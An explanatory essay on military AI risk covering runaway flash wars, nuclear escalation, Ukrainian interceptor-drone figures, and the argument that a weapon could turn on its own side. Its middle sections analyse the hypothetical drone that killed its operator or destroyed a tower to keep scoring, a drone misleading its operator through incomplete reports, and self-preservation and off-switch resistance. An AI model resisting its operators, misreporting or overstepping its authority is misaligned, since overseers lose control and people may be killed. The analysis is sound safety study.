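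Altmann and Sauer mention a smaller case that is closer to the loop in the model. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Two harmless-looking rules can cause this. If one seller always charges 1 per cent less than the other, and the other always charges 25 per cent more than the first, the price rises by about 24 per cent each time both update. The price took weeks to peak, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

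Markets also have protections that enemies in a crisis do not. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, under rules they accepted in advance. No authority can pause two navies this way, and as Altmann and Sauer point out, states have no common enforcer to impose shared fail-safes.

Market damage is also easier to undo than damage in a war. Exchanges cancelled some of that afternoon's trades, and buyers returned because the companies were worth about as much at three o'clock as at two. A pause in fighting cannot restore a sunken ship or its crew, and their loss gives the side that suffered it a new reason to fight.

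### Travel time and ammunition

The main objection to the flash-war argument is that missiles and drones, unlike the messages trading programs exchange, take time to arrive and eventually run out. Suppose that an officer in the model needs three minutes to notice the fighting, understand it and order a halt. At two seconds per round trip, 90 round trips have passed by then, and the formula gives a force about 28 million times the original, which no arsenal could supply.

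The objection is right about the size of such a battle but less convincing about its speed, because a system can respond to a launch without waiting for the impact. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles, which fly 15 kilometres to their targets in 50 seconds, and fires an average of 1.1 missiles for each one it responds to. If each side responds only when it has been hit, a round trip takes at least 100 seconds, and the number of missiles per salvo takes at least 20 minutes to grow tenfold. But if each side's software responds as soon as it detects a launch, 25 round trips of two seconds fit into the flight time of the first missile. If country A opens with one missile and the launchers can keep up, A fires almost all its missiles in about half a minute, before any of them has landed.

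A flash war fought with missiles and drones would be limited to the weapons already loaded and within reach, and the shooting would stop once both sides had fired them. That could still be a disaster for the crews involved, but it would be far smaller than the world war in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. To escalate that far, someone would have to bring up more weapons, which takes hours or days and gives people time to intervene.

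This limit applies much less to cyber operations. An attack on a computer network can cross the world in well under a second, and copying the software costs almost nothing. Militaries may also be most willing to delegate decisions to machines in this field. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, who said in 2016, while still in office, that the United States would not hand lethal authority to machines except for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". But cyber forces can still run out of usable weapons, because most depend on a particular flaw in the target's software and stop working once the defender finds and fixes it. It is therefore uncertain how far two automated cyber forces could escalate.

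False warnings are the other exception, since a warning system can report an attack when nothing has been launched. Altmann and Sauer recall that both superpowers received mistaken indications of a nuclear attack during the Cold War and afterwards. The causes included sunlight reflected from clouds and training tapes accidentally loaded into the warning system. Officers had time to check because ballistic missiles need 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers need hours. This travel time protected people only because the response also waited for a human decision. An automatic response would have removed that protection, even at the same missile speeds.

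### From a local clash to a catastrophe

A local clash could kill millions only if the fighting spread beyond the weapons that started it, and for that to happen, leaders would first have to escalate. They would learn of the battle after it was over, and each side's records might show the other firing first. If only machines were lost, a government could treat the incident as expensive but tolerable. That would be harder if sailors had died or the government had publicly promised to retaliate. People would at least be making the decisions by this stage, although under pressure and with poor information. Simulated crises offer some evidence about how they might choose.

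This escalation would be most dangerous if it involved nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems, command networks and exposed equipment such as antennas and sensors. Underwater drones might also find and follow ballistic missile submarines. Even if an attacker did not intend to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, or doubted that it could, the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, similarly argues that AI's effect on stability is likely to depend as much on what a state believes the technology can do as on what it can actually do.

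A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the danger therefore depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that trusts its second strike can wait and check the warning, so it has little reason to let machines speed up its decisions. It has more reason to do so if it doubts its second strike. Horowitz also thinks that awareness of AI's risks could make governments more cautious about using it near nuclear weapons.

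Horowitz's argument is reassuring about states whose submarines are secure. If underwater drones made those submarines easier to find, they would weaken the confidence on which the argument depends. Horowitz also says that AI has entered the nuclear field too recently for his claim to be tested empirically, so it is a theory about incentives.

The best-known case of a person stopping the process at this point dates from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz judges that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the system.

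That judgement is hard to test, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. The incident was also an error in one system and involved no exchange between machines. It matters to the flash-war argument because it shows what a person can contribute when there is time to doubt a warning. An officer in a flash war, however, would find a false alarm much more believable than Petrov did, because the two sides' machines would already be shooting at each other.

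The Soviet Union also built Perimeter to ensure retaliation. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever entered full service. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Governments were automating parts of nuclear war long before modern AI, and neither Perimeter nor Oko used machine learning.

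Without nuclear weapons, the path to a global catastrophe is much less clear. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold for such a catastrophe at one million deaths across at least several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. They conclude that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to reach this threshold in the near term, but that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has a significantly higher potential to do so.

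Maas and colleagues focus mostly on industry when they assess drones. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that small killer drones might cost $100 each. If half of them succeed and delivery doubles the cost, an attack that causes 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, less than one US Minuteman III missile with its warheads. At the same rate, a million casualties would require two million drones and $400 million. A large state could afford that, so Maas and colleagues look at production. According to a 2019 forecast, armed forces worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. By comparison, consumers bought around five million drones in 2020 alone.

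Maas and colleagues made their military forecast before small attack drones were mass-produced for the war in Ukraine, so this part of the argument is weaker now. They acknowledge that if all commercial factories switched to making weapons, they could make attacks on this scale possible, and that a motivated state could increase production. Their comparison with nuclear weapons has held up better. They quote an assessment that swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but would probably not match modern thermonuclear bombs. They also doubt that states that already have more destructive weapons would have much use for such a swarm.

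Those figures describe deliberate attacks on people. In a runaway interaction, drones would aim much of their fire at other machines, so the same number of drones would probably kill fewer people. A flash war between drone fleets might be serious, but the risk of global catastrophe comes mainly from the possibility that frightened governments might then use their nuclear weapons.

### Pauses, hotlines and agreements

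The five-second pause of 2010 suggests a remedy. A weapon could stop attacking after a set number of shots or seconds until a person renewed its authority. One side could adopt this limit without an agreement, and in the model a pause reduces that side's multiplier to zero. But an exchange stops every trader at once, while a navy that paused alone would leave its opponent free to fire. An enemy who knew about the pause could plan an attack around it. As a compromise, the weapon could keep shooting down incoming missiles during the pause and be barred only from striking the ships that launched them.

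Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 so that leaders could prevent unwanted escalation. A telephone call is too slow to interrupt an exchange that grows tenfold in 24 seconds, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when leaders have to decide whether the other side meant to start a war. Since a catastrophe would depend on those decisions, a hotline may be more useful than a slightly faster way of stopping the first clash.

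States could also keep their machines apart. Altmann and Sauer discuss an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to exclude nuclear weapons from their targets. They doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of capability, and they prefer a complete ban. But a ban would require states to give up even more, so the same objection applies to it more strongly. They answer that a ban would also deal with the legal and ethical problems, which might persuade governments to make the effort.

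Horowitz proposes a more modest measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy. This addresses one cause of the problem, because two navies that knew roughly how each other's drones reacted to an approach would be less likely to be surprised. But governments would still keep the most important rules secret, for the same reason armies do now.

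Any limit on autonomy is hard to verify. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and Altmann and Sauer note that the only difference may be a software setting, which a government could change back minutes after an inspection. They suggest fitting weapons with "glass boxes" that keep secure records of the data passing between each machine and its operators. After a suspected violation, a government would give the relevant records, in encrypted form, to an international body. The records could also help establish how a clash between machines started, but only if both governments, including the one whose machine fired first, handed them over.

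## The argument that a military system could act against its own side

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that killed its operator to get a higher score (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*). In Hamilton's story, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave final approval for each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so each refusal kept it from earning more. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. He said his team then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

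Hamilton described this as something "we" had done in simulation, but it had never happened. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact check, quotes the correction that the Society added on 2 June. In it, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment and did not need to run one to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

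By then the story had spread widely. *Be Nice to Your Drone*, a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing (2023), lists headlines announcing that a military drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. Some reports kept the error even after the correction. Asia Times opened an article with "a startling simulation", although it also mentioned that Hamilton had stressed that the scenario was hypothetical. The article also discussed a reported 2020 drone attack in Libya, in which the targets were enemy soldiers.

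Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events had occurred as Hamilton first described them, and could not establish where the thought experiment came from. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real weapon behaves. It does illustrate how a misspecified objective could turn a weapon against its operator, and readers can test that reasoning with simple arithmetic.

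### What the scoring rule rewards

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds 20 sites, but its operator forbids it to attack six of them, perhaps because they are next to houses. The drone scores 140 points if it obeys and destroys 14 sites, or 200 if it ignores the operator and destroys all 20. Obeying would score higher only if the penalty for disobeying were more than 60 points.

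A penalty of 61 would be enough in this case, but the gain from disobedience grows with the number of refusals. If the operator forbids 12 sites in a crowded city, the system earns 80 points by obeying him and 139 (200 minus 61) by ignoring him. A fixed penalty therefore fails when the operator refuses most often. The penalty must also be applied reliably. If the scoring program detects disobedience only one time in four, the penalty for ignoring six refusals has to exceed 240 to have the same average effect.

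The second half of Hamilton's story shows what happens when designers penalise one method of disobedience at a time. Suppose they take away 100 points for killing the operator:

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all six refusals | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Kills the operator, before the new rule | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Kills the operator, under the new rule | 200 | 100 | 100 |
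| Destroys the tower, under the new rule | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The new rule makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the system would still earn the 60-point reward for stopping his orders in any other way. The designers could also penalise attacks on the tower, but they would then have to think of every other way to interrupt an order.

Silencing the operator helps the drone only if it may fire unless he objects, in which case cutting him off gains it 60 points. If it needs his approval to fire, killing him at the start leaves it with a score of zero. According to the Society, Hamilton's drone needed a final "go" from a human, so the story does not quite work as he told it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* raised the related question of whether such a drone would have had to rewrite its own parameters. The argument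 fits a human on the loop, who can veto a strike, better than a human in the loop, who must approve it.

One remedy is to award points only for strikes that the operator has authorised. The drone then gains nothing by silencing him, but it may gain by misleading him. If the drone's reports are his only information and they leave out the houses, he may approve all 20 sites. The drone would then score 200 again, this time without anyone disobeying an order.

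A reader of Fear of Landing suggested another remedy, which is to award more points for obeying a refusal than for destroying a site. At 11 points per refusal, the obedient drone scores 140 plus 66, or 206, and beats the disobedient one. But the rule also rewards the drone for provoking refusals. If it proposes attacks on 30 empty barns and the operator refuses them all, it earns another 330 points without doing anything useful.

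The War Zone asked why the designers would use points for this purpose when they could block attacks on friendly forces outright. For example, they could use a geofence, a software boundary inside which the weapons will not fire. As long as the drone cannot alter the geofence, no score can outweigh it. A geofence would have protected the operator and the tower if both stood at a known base, but it would do less for troops who move, and it would not stop a misleading report.

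### How a drone could learn such a trick

Hamilton said the system "started realising" that the operator was in its way. Reinforcement learning, the method his story implies, does not require such understanding. The software tries actions many times, and training makes the actions that raise the score more likely. To learn to kill its operator, the drone would need only a simulation in which it could hit him and doing so stopped his refusals.

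Scharre made a similar point in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). He said that when such systems surprise their designers, they have usually taken directions literally or found a flaw in the reward, and have rarely gained some higher understanding and turned on a controller. One of his favourite examples is a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

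A drone that learns only by trial and error would probably have to attack many simulated operators before it could attack a real one, and its testers would have a good chance of noticing. Emelia Probasco, a former US Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction to the story was "this is why we test". A system that could work out how to attack its operator without having tried it would be harder to catch.

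### Why many goals could lead to the same conflict

A more general argument holds that almost any goal would give a capable system some reason to resist its operators, even if its scoring rule had no obvious flaw. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include tendencies to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and keep anyone from modifying their goals.

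A system cannot finish its task after someone has switched it off, so staying active helps with nearly every task, even if the system has no survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". More fuel, computing power or information usually helps too. A change of goal is also an obstacle, because a system with a new goal will stop working towards the old one.

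In *The superintelligent will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. He also claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, making a weapon more intelligent would not by itself make it pursue what its commanders intended.

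The argument applies to some weapons much better than to others. An attack drone that explodes against its target completes its task by destroying itself, so it has a reason to keep going only until it strikes. A drone with two hours of fuel also has little use for extra resources. But an order to turn back would prevent either from completing its task. The argument is stronger for software that runs an air-defence network for months, because officers would have many chances to interfere with its work. Unlike an aircraft, software can also copy itself. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro's later statement of his case, points out that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out.

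Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical post on a Utrecht University blog, summarises Omohundro's position as the belief that, for goal-seeking systems, the goals always justify the means. The argument depends heavily on that premise, because a system that pursued its task only within firm limits would not treat its operator as an obstacle. But it is hard to state those limits completely, as the tower in Hamilton's story illustrates.

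In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. Gallow found that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rationality biases it towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias makes some choices more likely across many possible agents, but it does not show that a particular weapon would resist an order, which depends on what its designers built.

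### A machine with a reason to defer

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a simple mathematical game to work out when a machine would let people switch it off.

A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The value may be positive or negative, and the robot does not know it for certain. The robot has three choices:

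- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human. Its incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

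Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. A perfectly rational human allows every good action and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative with such a human. It is greater than zero if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because waiting for the human's decision keeps the benefit of a good action and prevents the damage from a bad one.

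Take a drone that has found a vehicle. Striking it is worth 10 if it is a missile launcher and −20 if it is an ambulance. If the drone's software puts the chance of a launcher at 70 per cent, striking at once has an expected value of 7 − 6, or 1. Asking an operator who can always tell the difference is worth 7, because he allows the good strike and prevents the bad one. The table adds a less reliable operator and a more confident drone:

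| Chance of a launcher, according to the drone | Strike at once | Ask a perfect operator | Ask an operator who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the drone is 70 per cent sure that a strike is right, it does better by asking the operator first unless he is wrong nearly half the time. At 99 per cent, it does better by striking at once if he is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. At 100 per cent, any chance that he is wrong is a reason to bypass him. The drone in Hamilton's story is in this last position, because it treats its score as a complete measure of what is worth doing and can learn nothing from a refusal.

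Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more realistic model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and an unreliable passenger, so it should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also starts from the problem that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational.

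Designers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. A drone with no idea what its operator values would let the operator switch it off, but it would not know which actions were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a system becomes hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is too uncertain. They also find that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, as it would in most battles.

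The game also leaves out some of the hardest problems. It assumes that the robot already aims to serve the human, but building a machine with that aim is a large part of the difficulty. It covers a single decision, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about what is valuable. The paper acknowledges that if there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

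These assumptions are less likely to hold in war. An operator with a blurred video feed and five seconds to decide may well be wrong more than 2 per cent of the time, and jamming may stop his answer from arriving. An enemy could also send false orders. If a drone obeyed every refusal, the enemy could easily stop it, but if it learned to ignore suspicious refusals, it might also ignore genuine ones. Authenticating orders would help, but making a system more obedient to its operators can still increase the danger that an enemy will take it over.

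### What a system would need in order to turn on its operators

A scoring rule that rewards disobedience is not enough on its own. To work out for itself how to defeat its operators, a system would also need:

- **A model of its operators.** It must in some way represent that people can stop it, and that certain events, such as the loss of a radio tower, would prevent them from doing so.
- **A means of affecting them.** It could use a weapon, control of a communication link, or simply the reports on which they base their decisions.
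- **The ability to plan over time.** It must take steps that earn nothing in themselves, such as flying away from the missile sites to attack a tower, because they pay off later.

Most of today's autonomous weapons have only the means to harm their own side. The radar-hunting Harpy carries an explosive that could kill its own crew, but its task does not require it to represent the crew or to plan beyond the next target. It might still attack a friendly radar by mistake. Terminal guidance has an even narrower task, since it does not choose the target.

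Drones that coordinate with each other are a more complicated case. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a report that by 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that lets one operator pick a target and a group of drones organise the strike. These drones have to do some planning, but it concerns one another and the target, so they don't need a model of the operator. Kempkey and colleagues add that nobody has yet observed swarms in operational use selecting and attacking targets without any human input.

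Armed forces have begun to use general models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which have a different mix of abilities. Their training text includes much about officers, orders and deception, so they at least have material from which to form a model of their operators. When they work as AI agents, they can plan over many steps. They usually don't have direct control of a weapon, and the people who deploy them decide whether to grant it.

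A model that only writes intelligence summaries could still affect its operators by misleading them. In the scoring example, misleading the operator was the only method that still raised the score when only authorised strikes earned points. The risk would be greater if an army let a general model give orders to simpler weapons, because the combined system could then have all three abilities.

Having the abilities does not give a system a reason to use them. Nobody has to train a language model to maximise the number of missile sites destroyed, and most of its military tasks would be routine. Tests and incidents with AI agents provide much better evidence than Hamilton's story does on whether general models pursue goals against their instructions.

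### Why war might raise the risk

An August 2026 paper by Kempkey and colleagues examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not direct wars between great powers. One of its hypotheses is that such wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI, meaning systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. It proposes three ways this could happen.

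The first is haste, since a government that is losing ground may decide that waiting is more dangerous than using an AI system it does not fully trust. Making a system follow its designers' intentions takes time and may reduce its speed or freedom of action, so a desperate army might skip some of the work. This assumes that safety and military performance conflict, which may be false. Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that war could make leaders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure could be disastrous. They are unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that competition between AI developers already creates.

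Another concern is that a government could gradually give an AI system dangerous permissions. Suppose that a long civil war has killed or driven away many of a country's experienced staff officers. The government gives an AI agent access to internal messages, then lets it assign drones and fuel, and finally stops reviewing its decisions because nobody has time. Each step gives the agent more information and power, and the last also makes it harder to notice if the agent is pursuing the wrong objective. According to Kempkey and colleagues, this mechanism is most plausible in fragile states that have been at war for a long time. It would be weaker, or might even reverse, if AI helped officials supervise decisions instead of replacing them.

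War could also make a failure harder to detect and stop. Outsiders may have little reliable information from a conflict zone, and even if they learn of a failure, they may be unable to trace it to an AI system. There may then be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. Satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information could make such failures easier to see, but they would mostly show physical effects, such as a destroyed tower, and not the software's objective.

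Military secrecy makes this worse even in peacetime. After the Air Force denied Hamilton's account, The War Zone noted that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where he worked. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force might have run. There is no good reason to think the denial was false, but outsiders had little except the Air Force's word. If a test had gone wrong, other armies using similar software might never have heard of it.

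Kempkey and colleagues also expect more failures when many AI systems and people interact, even if no system is pursuing a harmful objective. These failures are closer to runaway interaction than to a system acting against its own side.

The paper calls its hypothesis about loss of control the most speculative of the three it examines, and does not estimate the risk. All three mechanisms depend on smaller states or armed groups obtaining highly capable AI, and the paper does not forecast when that might happen. It also does not measure the risk from wars between great powers. A threatened great power could be just as hasty and would have more capable systems, though it would probably also have more people to supervise them.

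### Why war might lower it

Commanders have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might attack them. They depend on their weapons to survive, and they often distrust automation that takes control away from people. Hamilton had worked on a system that takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Fear of Landing repeats a claim by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, that it has saved ten pilots. Hamilton told the London conference that pilots had resisted it because it took control of the aircraft. Pilots who objected to software designed to save them would probably object more strongly to software that could fire on their own base.

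Armies routinely restrict what each subordinate knows and may decide, and they can also restrict software in this way. A drone does not need access to its operator's location, and a model that recommends targets does not need control of the radio network or the ability to change its own permissions. Such limits remove the means of attacking the operators, even if designers do not get the system's objective exactly right.

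Testing should catch many of the remaining faults. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the reviews required by the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed people considering safety problems early. He had helped revise the directive, so he was partly defending his own work.

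Shanahan is probably right about a fault as crude as the one in the story. But a simulation can reveal only what its designers include. If they leave out the communication tower, or make it indestructible, the drone will never attack it in a test. The directive governs weapon systems, so a general model that only writes intelligence summaries might not receive the same review. Shanahan called the scenario fictional "right now" in June 2023, when AI agents could do much less than they can in 2026.

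War also puts pressure on armies to weaken these safeguards. The War Zone observed that drones can be more effective when they have more autonomy, so armies may increasingly see the human operator as a hindrance. A commander who would never accept a drone that fired on its own base might still accept one that needed human approval less often and destroyed more targets.

Commanders' dislike of unreliable weapons protects them only from failures they can see. They would immediately ground a drone that killed its operator. But a drone that persuaded its operator to approve strikes on all 20 missile sites, including the six beside the houses, would report a perfect score, and commanders might order more drones like it.

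## What combat and flight trials show

The air war over Ukraine is the largest case so far of machines destroying machines. Russia sends attack drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations almost every night. Most are versions of the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to a programmed location and explodes. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. Ukraine attacks Russia in the same way. Russia shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones during the year, according to Russian Defence Ministry claims reported in Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026).

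Almost all the published figures come from the two armies, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Few outsiders can check the figures directly, but readers can check them against each other.

### Interceptor drones in early 2026

Earlier in the war, Ukraine relied mostly on heavy machine guns and jamming to stop Shaheds, and occasionally used missiles. It began using interceptor drones on a large scale in August 2025, according to *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* (Varenikova, 2026), a New York Times report in Spanish translation. Radar or microphones give a crew the target's rough position. A pilot then steers the interceptor by its video feed until it rams the Shahed or explodes beside it. A commander in Lazar's Group, a National Guard drone formation, told Military Times that his crews most needed better radar.

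By February 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force was crediting interceptors with one in three of the aerial targets it destroyed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed around Kyiv.

Monthly totals of interceptor kills rose quickly, though not steadily. Syrskyi reported more than 1,500 in February and, according to LB.ua's *У березні кількість застосування і збиття російських дронів перехоплювачами зросла удвічі* (2026), more than 2,300 in March. TSN's *Збили 2100 цілей за місяць* reported his April total of more than 2,100 for all of Ukraine's "small air defence". It is unclear whether that total included more than 500 kills by helicopters. If it did, interceptors destroyed about 1,600 drones in April, fewer than in March. In May they destroyed more than 3,500.

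When he announced the May total, Syrskyi claimed that interceptors now brought down most Shaheds and other air attack weapons (Interfax-Ukraine's *Interceptor drones already destroying majority of Russian air attack weapons*). Censor.NET's *Over 57,000 enemy air targets destroyed during May, according to Air Force* (2026) gives the Air Force's own count for the month: 5,053 Shahed-type drones, 1,316 reconnaissance drones and 50,894 drones of other types. If all 3,500 interceptor kills were Shaheds, interceptors accounted for 69 per cent of Shahed kills. If the 3,500 included all the reconnaissance drones and the rest were Shaheds, the share was 43 per cent. These figures make the claim plausible but do not prove it.

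The interceptors' share falls to about 6 per cent when all 57,263 drones are counted. The Air Force did not explain how its forces stopped the other 50,894. In later months it described a similar number as "tactical-level" drones that its forces had "neutralized", a word that Ukrainian officials also use for jamming. Much of the fighting between machines may therefore consist of cutting radio links.

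### Success rates and the cost of a kill

Interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed about 1,500 drones, a rate of roughly 24 per cent. In March both sorties and kills rose by nearly 55 per cent, so the rate hardly changed. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Fox News in late 2025 that interceptors succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, which the February figures do not support if he meant kills per flight.

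Both figures could be right if they measure different things. An interceptor may take off and never find its target, or arrive too late to attack. If 40 per cent of sorties got close enough to attack and 60 per cent of those attacks succeeded, 24 per cent of all sorties would end in a kill. In May the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the interceptors' Shahed interception rate had doubled in four months (Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026)). He may have meant kills per sortie or the share of all Shaheds that interceptors shot down. Even if kills per sortie had doubled from 24 per cent, they would have reached 48 per cent, which is still below 60.

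Military Times gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 per interceptor. A widely used model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Dividing the price by the success rate gives the cost of the interceptors that each kill uses up:

| Price of one interceptor | Cost per kill at 24% | Cost per kill at 60% |
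|---|---|---|
| $2,300 | about $9,700 | about $3,800 |
| $3,000 | about $12,600 | $5,000 |
| $5,000 | about $21,000 | about $8,300 |

The 24 per cent column assumes that every sortie uses up a drone. If pilots can land and reuse drones that find no target, the true cost is closer to the right-hand column. Neither column includes radar, crews or the damage from Shaheds that get through.

Even at the lower rate, interceptors cost less than the real Shaheds they destroy. Military Times cites an estimate that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000 to make, while one Patriot missile costs more than $3 million. At that price, a $5,000 interceptor would cost less per kill than a Shahed if it succeeded more than about 14 per cent of the time. Interceptors are less economical against the foam and plywood decoys that make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. A crew that uses $21,000 worth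 of interceptors on one decoy has probably spent more than the decoy cost to make.

A low success rate strains the supply of pilots more than the supply of interceptors. Destroying 1,000 drones takes about 4,200 sorties at 24 per cent but about 1,700 at 60 per cent. Ukraine does not seem to be short of interceptors. It made 100,000 in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council, and front-line units received more than 1,500 a day in December and January. At that pace, four weeks of deliveries would be 42,000 interceptors, nearly seven times the number of sorties in February.

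Part of the gap may arise because units at the front use interceptors against small drones that Syrskyi's total leaves out. Fakty's *У лютому дрони-перехоплювачі знищили понад 1,5 тис. російських БпЛА* (2026) reports that Syrskyi blamed bad weather and a shortage of weapons for a difficult February. SkyFall, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Varenikova that it alone could build 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough pilots was the harder problem. This is good evidence that operators, more than machines, limit the size of a remotely operated force.

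### Jet-powered drones change the balance

A Sting interceptor flies at up to just over 300 kilometres per hour, fast enough to chase a propeller-driven Shahed from behind. In the summer of 2026 Russia began launching large numbers of Shaheds with jet engines, which can reach about 400. An interceptor that falls behind a jet-powered Shahed cannot catch up, so its pilot has to meet the target from the front or the side and may get only one attempt. Crews also have less time to detect the drone and work out where it is going.

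Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count about 350 jet launches in June and 1,500 in July. An Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, later gave totals of 2,800 for August and more than 3,500 for September, in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. The last column of the table below is a calculation from the other two:

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share shot down | Not shot down, per week |
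|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,500 | about 40% | about 200 |
| August | 2,800 | about 60% | about 250 |
| September | over 3,500 | 55% | about 370 |
| October | about 3,900 | 66% | about 300 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

The September rate is Zelenskyy's, from UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at* (2026). He gave a lower launch total of about 2,730, perhaps because he spoke before the end of the month. UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026) reports an Air Force count of 1,935 jet kills, which is also 55 per cent of 3,500.

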